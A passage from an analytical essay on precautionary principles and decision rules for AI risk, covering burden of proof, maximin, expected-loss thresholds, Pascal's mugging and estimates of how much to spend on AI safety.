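Bengio later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which does put the burden of proof on developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it.

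Unlike the Wingspread group, the signatories specify a standard of proof, and it is demanding. In Cotra's history of climate science, a consensus took about eighty years to form. That history is usually used to argue against waiting for agreement before taking precautions, but it also suggests how long a ban could last if lifting it requires agreement. If scientists took as long to agree that superintelligence was safe, most of the signatories would not live to see the ban end. They may think the delay worthwhile, but it is a drawback of the proposal.

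The statement does not cover today's language models. It would cover the paradigm only if language models can lead to superintelligence, which is disputed. Someone who is sure they can't might sign the statement and expect to give up nothing. But officials enforcing the ban would have to guess which projects might lead to superintelligence, and they might guess wrong. The statement also leaves out dangers from systems well short of superintelligence.

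### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. As a general rule it is much too cautious, because it means giving up any gain, however large and likely, for a slightly better worst case. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, set out conditions under which he thought it was reasonable. His example is a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second option, giving up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

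The example has the features that Gardiner requires. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the option that maximin rejects could have an unacceptable outcome. The feared outcome also has to be realistic. Gardiner thought that climate change was a good case for the rule and that a reasonable case could be made for applying it to genetically modified crops.

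A disputed AI paradigm comes closest to meeting the condition about probabilities. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor treat similar ignorance about extinction as a reason not to restrict AI, while Gardiner argues from the same premise to nearly the opposite conclusion. But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often say at least that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. Ignorance can also be temporary. For example, researchers can test whether a language model helps amateurs with laboratory work, and the condition may stop applying to that danger as results come in.

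The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and nearly everyone cares about those. The size of the loss depends on the precaution. Testing a model before release might take some money and a few weeks, while a ban would forfeit everything useful that the paradigm would have produced. Sunstein adds that the rule risks being trivial where it does apply, because nobody needs a principle to decide to avoid a catastrophe when doing so sacrifices almost nothing.

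Sceptics who make ceiling claims may be closer to satisfying this condition than they realise. If larger language models will bring little improvement, a society would lose little by not building them. This does not justify withdrawing the models people already use, and a model that falls well short of a good scientist could still be worth a lot of money. But it is hard to argue both that the paradigm is nearly exhausted and that pausing its development would be a disaster.

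Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but to meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes, the cautious option also has to guarantee a minimum that people can live with. It would not do so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin could not choose between them.

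Requiring outcomes to be realistic brings back the original disagreement. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster explains that a precautionary principle should not apply to every imaginable catastrophe, and reports that fellow philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Someone who makes a ceiling claim may think that a catastrophe caused by language models fails this test. Others will cite the 2022 survey, described by Druzin and colleagues, in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

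An improbable threat can still pass the test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik holds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certain not to happen, provided there are scientific reasons to take it seriously, such as precedent, analogy or a coherent explanation of how it would occur. Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement does not exclude it by that standard, since he calls it improbable, not impossible. People who fear the paradigm therefore have the modest burden of describing a credible way for it to cause the harm. Once they have done so, a sceptic has to find fault with that account and can't dismiss it just because it sounds like science fiction.

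Gardiner presented his rule as the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this with examples from navigation, where several practices together match people's intuitions better than his rule does. Sunstein writes that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster's earlier use of nuclear power to illustrate similar reasoning, now "look badly out of date".

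### Risks on every side

Sunstein's best-known objection, from 2003, concerns the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He thinks it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. A ban on language models might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a medical discovery or deprive hospitals of a tool for finding flaws in their software before criminals do. The principle therefore forbids allowing the models, banning them, or any compromise between the two, because every option carries some risk.

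He argues that people believe the principle gives them guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. With AI, a rogue machine from a film is much easier to picture than a patient who dies because a drug arrived five years late. But picturing rogue machines can also make the whole danger look silly, so it isn't obvious whether this bias leads people to overestimate or underestimate it.

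Sunstein accepts the weaker versions and finds them useful because some people do demand certainty. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

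Sunstein (2006) later argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. His reasons are that people sometimes underestimate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should matter, that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all. This principle avoids much of the paralysis, because most side effects of regulation, even serious ones such as a delayed drug, are not catastrophic.

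The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that a rule about catastrophes can still be self-defeating if it applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell explain that his objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. There might be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, so belief might also lead to eternal suffering. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. If careful companies paused their work on AI, a reckless one might build a dangerous system first. A world that gave up advanced AI might later face a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

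The natural remedy is to require more than a mere possibility of catastrophe and then ask which catastrophe is better supported by evidence. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence the principle requires before it applies, the less it helps with uncertain threats, which were the reason for having it. They suspect that nobody can state the principle precisely without making it implausible. Sunstein's 2024 article raises a similar problem about money. A society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to eliminate even one may have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard that is 90% likely.

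Sunstein still thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." Excessive precaution is easier to accept in the form of a testing programme than a ban, and he would still have regulators consider the best-case outcomes that a ban would rule out.

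### What a developer would have to show

Another objection is that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so enforcing the demand for one literally would stop all AI development. If officials relaxed the demand, companies might meet it without making anyone much safer, either by submitting thousands of pages of documents that only the largest could afford to write or by proving something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a model never uses a particular insult.

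Narayanan and Kapoor's position had the opposite problem, because it required evidence that people who fear AI could not produce. The remedy in both cases is to lower the standard of proof, which a government can do without changing who bears the burden. In many countries a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, but it does so with clinical trials, not a mathematical proof. Regulators can still set the standard too high, and patients then go without medicines that would have helped them.

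The penalty for failing to meet the standard can also be milder than a ban. Sunstein describes the legal scholar Richard Stewart's four versions of the principle. One would prohibit an activity unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk, while another would only require supporters who can't show this to use the best available technology. Under the second version, an AI developer who could not show that a model was safe would have to adopt the best available safeguards but could still release it. This is much less burdensome than a ban, but it offers little protection if the best safeguards are poor.

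For today's language models, a government could ask for evidence that companies know how to gather, such as whether amateurs perform better at dangerous laboratory tasks with a model's help. The evidence would not be conclusive, but people could argue about it sensibly. For superintelligence, any serious standard would probably stop companies from building it for now, since Bengio says that nobody has a satisfactory way to demonstrate control even over current advanced systems. People who signed the October 2025 statement asked for a ban, so they have little reason to object. People who want safety shown first but say they oppose a ban have to explain what evidence they would accept.

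### One model or all of them

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that the precautionary principle might not permit a ban, let alone require one. Whether it does depends on how many decisions people consider at once. One slightly better model adds very little risk and may bring considerable benefits, so the principle would probably favour building it, and the same is true of each model after that. The risk becomes large enough for the principle to recommend caution only when people consider all the models together.

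Suppose each new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A company could judge that risk acceptable every time. After a hundred models, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Nobody could point to the model that made the total unacceptable, because each added about the same amount of risk.

Vredenburgh says that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge one model or all of them together, and that the two approaches give conflicting advice. She doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change. This matters especially in disputes about a paradigm, which includes models that nobody has built yet. If a law required developers to prove each model safe, every model could pass without anyone addressing the danger of the paradigm as a whole.

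Vredenburgh also replies to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might prevent it. She likes that this approach shifts the burden of proof onto people who are confident that humanity will survive, since they have to say what will save it. One of the philosophers' answers is a technical plateau, meaning that AI stops improving before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, but she thinks a plateau would protect people from only some of the risks.

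Vredenburgh's argument uses a distinction from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). A decisive risk is the risk of a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a very capable system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society. Vredenburgh compares the first to nuclear war and the second to a financial crisis. Over the years, many banks reduce their cash reserves and become more dependent on one another, though none intends to wreck the economy, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings the system down.

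If companies, armies and governments all come to depend on AI in this way, the systems don't have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. Even if a ceiling claim is correct, the danger could grow as people put the same limited models to more uses. Showing that each model was safe on its own would do little to prevent this. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring whole systems instead, as central banks do when they use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. She admits that researchers have more work to do before they can measure society's vulnerability to AI this way, and she explains how the danger could arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

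### Extra weight for bad outcomes

A precautionary approach can consider more than the worst case. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) proposes counting every outcome but giving the worse ones extra weight. Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1, success as a musician is worth 10 and failure at either is worth 0. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better.

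A cautious person might give success less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability. Law then scores 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98, and music scores 0.1² × 10, or 0.1. Law would still score higher if a musical career were worth 90, but not if it were worth 100. Unlike maximin, this method allows a large enough gain to outweigh the risk. Buchak thinks many different degrees of caution are reasonable when people make choices about their own lives.

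Buchak argues for much more caution when people choose for others. If nobody knows how the others feel about risk, the chooser should take a risk for them only if every reasonable person would take it. She concludes that governments should accept limits on human activity that require large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, even if that risk is fairly small. AI developers also impose risks on people who have not agreed to them, many of whom are not yet born. Her method is difficult to apply to AI because it needs probabilities, and Gardiner turned to maximin for cases in which nobody has any.

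## The view that expected losses should decide

People who accept that a missed danger and a false alarm would both do harm don't have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. They can choose the option with the lower expected loss, which is found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Jeffrey's skater did much the same sum on the bank of the lake. For an AI paradigm, the sum gives the probability of danger above which preparing has a lower expected loss than not preparing.

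### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the paradigm becomes dangerous, *C* the cost of preparing, and *L* the loss if the danger arrives and nobody has prepared. Preparation rarely prevents all the harm, so let *e* be the share of *L* that it prevents.

A society that does not prepare has an expected loss of *pL*. A society that prepares pays *C* whatever happens and still suffers the rest of the harm if the danger comes, so its expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Preparing is cheaper when *C* is less than *peL*, or in other words when

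*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose preparing costs 1, the danger would cause a loss of 200, and preparing would avert a quarter of that loss. (These numbers are invented, and people disagree widely about the real ones.) The threshold is then 1/(0.25 × 200), or 2%. At a 2% probability of danger, preparing and not preparing both have an expected loss of 4. At 5%, preparing lowers the expected loss from 10 to 8.5, and at 1%, preparing raises it from 2 to 2.5.

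The burden of proof then becomes a probability threshold of 2%. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that its probability is below that threshold, and anyone who wants society to prepare has to show that it is above. Showing that the danger is unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it, because a danger with a 30% probability is also unlikely. Showing that the probability is above 2% takes some evidence, but far less than proving that the danger is real.

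Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that language models have a ceiling below the level at which they could do serious harm. The remaining 10% is five times the threshold, so her belief in a ceiling alone does not justify dismissing the danger. But if she also thinks that language models without this ceiling would have only a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, her overall probability of danger is 1%. That is below the threshold, so she can reasonably oppose the preparation.

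Each precaution has its own threshold. Suppose a testing programme costs 1, while a ban costs 40 and averts 80% of the loss. The ban is better than doing nothing if the probability of danger is above 25%, but it is better than testing only if the probability is above about 35%, because testing would already avert some of the loss. These thresholds quantify Sunstein's advice to match the response to the evidence.

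The share of harm that preparation averts matters as much as the size of the harm. If the testing programme averted only 1% of the loss, its threshold would be 50%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. One commenter thought the chance was far lower, but added that 1% would not change his mind. In his view, nobody can usefully research a technology that doesn't exist, and AI safety already gets plenty of money. This implies that *e* is close to zero for any further spending. If he is right, he can reject the spending without showing that the danger is improbable. His argument is weaker against precautions such as hospital plans for an epidemic, which are useful even if nobody knows how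 the AI system works.

The formula also assumes that society has to decide now, and the threshold can change if it is possible to wait and learn more.

### Three rules on one table

Like maximin, the minimax regret rule doesn't use probabilities. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from what would have been the best choice, given how things turned out. People who follow the rule choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

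| | Loss if dangerous | Loss if never dangerous | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | 151 | 1 | 151 | 1 | 1 + 150*p* |
| **Do not prepare** | 200 | 0 | 200 | 49 | 200*p* |

Under maximin, society prepares even if the probability of danger is one in a billion, because its worst-case loss is 151 with preparation and 200 without. Under minimax regret, it also prepares, because preparing unnecessarily adds a loss of 1, while failing to prepare for a real danger adds 49. Only the expected-loss rule makes the answer depend on whether the probability of danger is above 2%.

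Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when preparation is more expensive. If it costs 30, the worst loss is 180 with preparation and 200 without, so maximin still favours preparing. But the largest regret is now 30 for preparing and 20 for not preparing, so minimax regret favours doing nothing. Expected loss favours preparing only if the probability of danger is above 60%. In a table with two choices and two outcomes, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected loss with a probability of one half, so people who adopt it to avoid guessing a probability act as if they had guessed 50%.

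Expected loss is the most defensible rule when people can give at least a rough range for the probability. If one expert says 5% and another says 40%, they can agree to pay for the testing programme without settling their dispute. A range of 1% to 5%, which Sunstein thought regulators could often give, includes the threshold, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. But a wrong choice within that range adds little to the expected loss. Preparing when the probability is really 1% adds 0.5, and not preparing when it is really 5% adds 1.5.

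Minimax regret is reasonable when nobody can narrow the probability down at all, because it at least counts the loss from a false alarm. Maximin is reasonable only under Gardiner's stricter conditions, and a precaution with a loss of 1 is more likely to meet them than one with a loss of 30.

Both of these rules become unreliable if preparing could itself lead to catastrophe. Suppose preparing creates a one-in-a-million chance that careful companies will pause their work and a reckless company will then cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, with a loss of 200. The worst loss from preparing is now 201, one more than from not preparing, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret from preparing is also 201, so minimax regret does too. But the expected loss from preparing rises by only 0.0002. The answer under either rule may therefore depend on which remote catastrophes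 people happen to think of.

### Weather warnings and legal proof

Weather forecasters use a version of the action threshold in their cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A road authority, for example, can pay to grit the roads or risk a larger loss if ice forms. If gritting prevents the whole loss, the authority should grit when the probability of ice is above *C*/*L*, the cost of gritting divided by the loss. Studies cited by Richardson put this ratio at 0.125 for winter gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.05 should protect the crop if the chance of damaging weather is 6%.

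*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) describes how researchers still use the model to value forecasts. The model is a less reliable guide to AI, because forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days of weather and nobody has a comparable record for AI paradigms. Richardson also points out that the model is for people who care only about their average expense over the long run.

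Lawyers face a similar choice when they set standards of proof. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, suggests in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that much of the appeal of this 50% threshold is that it stands out, since the only other obvious choices are 0% and 100%. He asks readers to imagine doctors operating on everyone who is 51% likely to have a disease and on nobody who is 49% likely to have it. It would be absurd to do this without considering the operation's likely benefits and harms. Kaplow concludes that when deciding whether to permit a future activity, the right threshold "could be anything". An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting him carry hazardous chemicals than before giving him an ordinary licence.

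In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) also works out how strong the evidence must be to justify prohibiting an activity. He measures its strength by the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence would be if the activity were harmful than if it were harmless. This ratio must exceed the prior odds that the activity is harmless, multiplied by the loss from a needless prohibition and divided by the gain from a justified one.

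With the invented numbers, needless preparation loses 1 and justified preparation gains 49, so preparation is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. A sceptic who starts at one in a thousand, or odds of 999 to 1 against danger, should support preparation if she sees evidence more than 999/49, or about 20, times as likely if the paradigm is dangerous as if it is harmless. This fits Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, but the evidence only has to raise her probability above 2%. Someone who starts at 10% should prepare already, and a dismisser would need evidence more than five times as likely if the paradigm is harmless to change his mind.

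Kaplow's work also suggests two harms that are easy to leave out of *C*. First, the standard for approving drugs influences which drugs companies try to develop, and a licensing rule for AI would similarly discourage companies from building some useful systems. Second, governments can abuse a low standard of proof, and Kaplow thinks a very high one may be best where officials might use the law against their opponents. A government that could shut down a company by asserting a 2% chance of disaster could use that power against companies it disliked.

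### An honest forecast and a cautious decision

When errors in one direction are much more harmful, it can make sense to shift a forecast on purpose. Suppose a hospital will need between 100 and 200 units of blood next month, with every number in between equally likely. Each missing unit does nine times as much harm as each wasted unit. The average need is 150, but the hospital should order 190 to have a 90% chance of having enough. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast to account for errors that are not equally harmful. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* extends this work and finds that the best shift generally varies over time. If the hospital learned that it would need between 140 and 160 units, the best order would fall to 158, which is only 8 units above the average need instead of 40.

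The hospital should still tell others that it expects to need 150. If it reported 190, a blood bank might add its own safety margin and collect far too much. Similarly, a researcher who calls a 3% chance of catastrophe likely because she wants people to act makes it harder for a government to apply its own threshold.

Weather forecasts support Jeffrey's advice to report a probability. Richardson found that, for rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, a single yes-or-no forecast had no value for people whose cost-loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of people, because each person could choose how high the probability had to be before acting.

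Another reason to keep the forecast separate is that false alarms make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. They estimate that running to help costs the villagers $60 in lost work and that a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%, although up to nine in ten of his warnings might then be false. In the fable, the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms. Under one simple assumption about how false alarms reduce trust, the best threshold for a warning rises to about 58%, even when responding costs very little.

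A boy who can only shout "Wolf!" or keep quiet has to guess both what the villagers stand to lose and how patient they are with false alarms. If he tells them the probability of a wolf instead, he doesn't have to guess either of these things. Roulston and Smith think forecasters should report their best estimate without adjusting it for the audience. Officials who issue public warnings still have to consider the audience's patience.

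### Fermi's ten per cent

In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard suspected that the splitting released neutrons. Those neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls asking his colleague Isidor Rabi to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would take notice if a doctor gave him the same chance of dying from pneumonia.

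Rabi objected to the word "remote", not to Fermi's estimate of 10%, because the word made the estimate sound like a reason to do nothing. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. These are compatible, because the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to do, so Fermi could have kept his estimate and still agreed to secrecy.

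Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and in March detected the neutrons with Walter Zinn in a single afternoon. The physicists then argued about whether to publish. After a French group published similar results, Fermi thought secrecy was pointless. Rabi also wanted Szilard to give way, partly because he believed word had already spread to Illinois, although Szilard says the colleague there had promised to keep the secret. Rabi's two opinions are consistent, because a 10% chance of disaster can justify a precaution, but not one that has stopped working, meaning its *e* is close to zero.

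According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi was not convinced until two years later that anyone could build a bomb.

People remember the story because the chain reaction turned out to be possible, and one could easily collect stories about dangers given a 10% chance that never happened. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book warning about AI, retells the exchange but rejects any lesson that would apply to every remote possibility.

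### Pascal's mugging

One objection to deciding by expected loss is that it seems to require taking every remote possibility seriously if the stakes are high enough. If *L* were 200 billion instead of 200, the action threshold would be one in 50 billion.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

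Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in the 2007 post *Pascal’s Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people. He worried that someone can describe an enormous number in a few symbols, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

Bengio replies to the comparison with Pascal's wager that the probability is not tiny, and this reply also applies to Pascal's mugging. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes decision, regardless of the probability. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 38 trillion times as high as Pascal's estimate for the mugger.

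This is a good reply to critics who accept estimates of that size. It doesn't answer a critic whose own estimate is minute, or an advocate who makes up for weak evidence by counting trillions of people who might live in the future. Leaving out the future people is one way to check whether an argument depends on such numbers. If the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify a precaution, its supporters don't need an argument like the mugger's.

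Other replies try to repair the rule itself. One is that far-fetched possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might just as easily kill people because he received the money. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly, because with stakes this large the slightest difference in probability would decide the choice. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people whose fates would depend on one person. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead people to ignore such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention.

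Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. This is sensible advice for anyone who estimates a probability like one in 10 quadrillion, because no experience could have taught them to tell it apart from one in 10 trillion.

A more drastic remedy, proposed in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, is to limit how much any possibility can count by requiring that its probability multiplied by its value never exceed some fixed bound. This defeats the mugger's argument, but Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving up expected value does not remove the difficulty. On their account, a rule that isn't reckless, meaning that it doesn't favour giving up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous, may be timid,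 meaning that it sometimes permits people to pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A rule that avoids both must allow that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Nobody has yet found a solution to Pascal's mugging that everyone accepts. But estimates of danger from AI between 0.1% and 10% are far above the tiny probabilities that cause it, so governments can use an action threshold for these estimates while philosophers continue to debate the problem.

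### Caution between expected loss and maximin

Judged by expected loss, a 2% chance of losing 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 4. This is reasonable for an orchard owner who faces frost every year, because good and bad years average out. Buchak gives the example of choosing between a certain $4 and a coin flip for $10. People might reasonably disagree about a single flip, but over a long series nearly everyone should prefer the coin, because it will almost certainly pay about $5 a flip on average. But a society might face a dangerous AI paradigm only once, and if the danger were extinction, there would be no later years to make up for the loss.

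Buchak applies her extra weight for worse outcomes to a simplified choice between two climate policies. Under an industrious policy, future people have a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Under a precautionary policy, the chance of disaster falls to 1%, but the good outcome is worth 0. The expected values are −25 and −100, so the industrious policy is better on average. If people are cautious enough to give the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the weight, the scores become roughly −764 and −248, and the precautionary policy is better.

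Applying the same degree of caution to the invented AI example gives the better outcome a weight of (1 − *p*) raised to the power 2.5, instead of its probability, 1 − *p*. Preparing is the better choice when this weight is below 0.98, which happens when *p* is above about 0.8%. This caution lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.8%, whereas maximin would lower it to zero.

Buchak speculates that this degree of caution is close to the most a reasonable person could have. If so, attitudes to risk determine whether to prepare only for people who put the probability of danger between 0.8% and 2%. These estimates differ by much more than that, so in most disputes over whether to prepare, the probability matters more than the degree of caution.

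Giving bad outcomes extra weight doesn't solve Pascal's problem either. It makes a tiny chance of a huge gain almost worthless, so Pascal would keep his wallet unless the mugger promised far more. But it also gives a tiny chance of a huge loss two and a half times its usual weight, so Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens to kill people, becomes even harder to refuse.

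## How large the two losses are

In the invented example, society lost 1 by preparing, and 200 if the danger came and it had not prepared. People who want more precaution usually think the real losses are even more lopsided, because a false alarm wastes money while a missed danger might kill everyone. That is plausible when the precaution is a research grant, but much less obvious when it is a ban, which could also cause deaths.

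### The price of a small risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease killed 1.3 million people in the United States, where the mortality risk was roughly 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

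Jones's second argument uses the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. The figure is meant for small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payments over that time, and he suggests 5–10% of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive today and treats extinction as no worse than the sum of their deaths.

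### How well the money works

The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, but no spending programme would do that, so Jones builds a model in which the effectiveness of spending matters as much as the size of the risk. In his baseline case, the chance of extinction after ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and further spending has diminishing returns.

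In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the share to 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, the part of it that spending could remove between none and all, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, even with no weight on future generations, and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, spending nothing would become best if spending were a fifth as effective or if the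 initial risk were 0.1%.

Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research changes the chance of extinction, so "most scenarios" means most of the combinations that Jones chose to simulate. His percentages also look too high for his own inputs. He calculates that in the baseline case, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total nearly 1.6 years' GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The equations appear to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. Counting the cost of all ten years would lower the recommended shares and make spending nothing the best choice more often.

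The $10 million figure still provides a simpler test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Someone should refuse to pay if they think the whole risk is 0.05%, or that it is 5% but no research could reduce it.

### What people spend now

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

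Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The totals are rough because many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice and some will go to other causes. They also leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. $1.85 billion is only about 0.006% of US GDP.

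In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the CEO, Alexander Berger, discusses an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion a year in new donations. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would still be about an eighth of Jones's 1%.

A small programme needs a much smaller reduction in risk to justify its cost than a large one does. At $10 million a life, $1.85 billion is the value of 185 lives, so the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone in the United States dying by about one in two million. If the spending were only as effective as in Jones's baseline case, it would lower the chance by about one in five million, which is too little. If the initial risk were 5%, close to the median in the expert survey he cites, the reduction would be large enough. Counting people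 in other countries would make the case for the spending much stronger.

The first few billion dollars may also work better than the average dollar in a programme costing a year's GDP, because funders can choose the best projects first. There is a little evidence that good projects still lack funding. In 2026 a new funder, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for only 33. Those grants averaged about $30,000, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could spend $310 billion well.

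### The deaths that delay would allow

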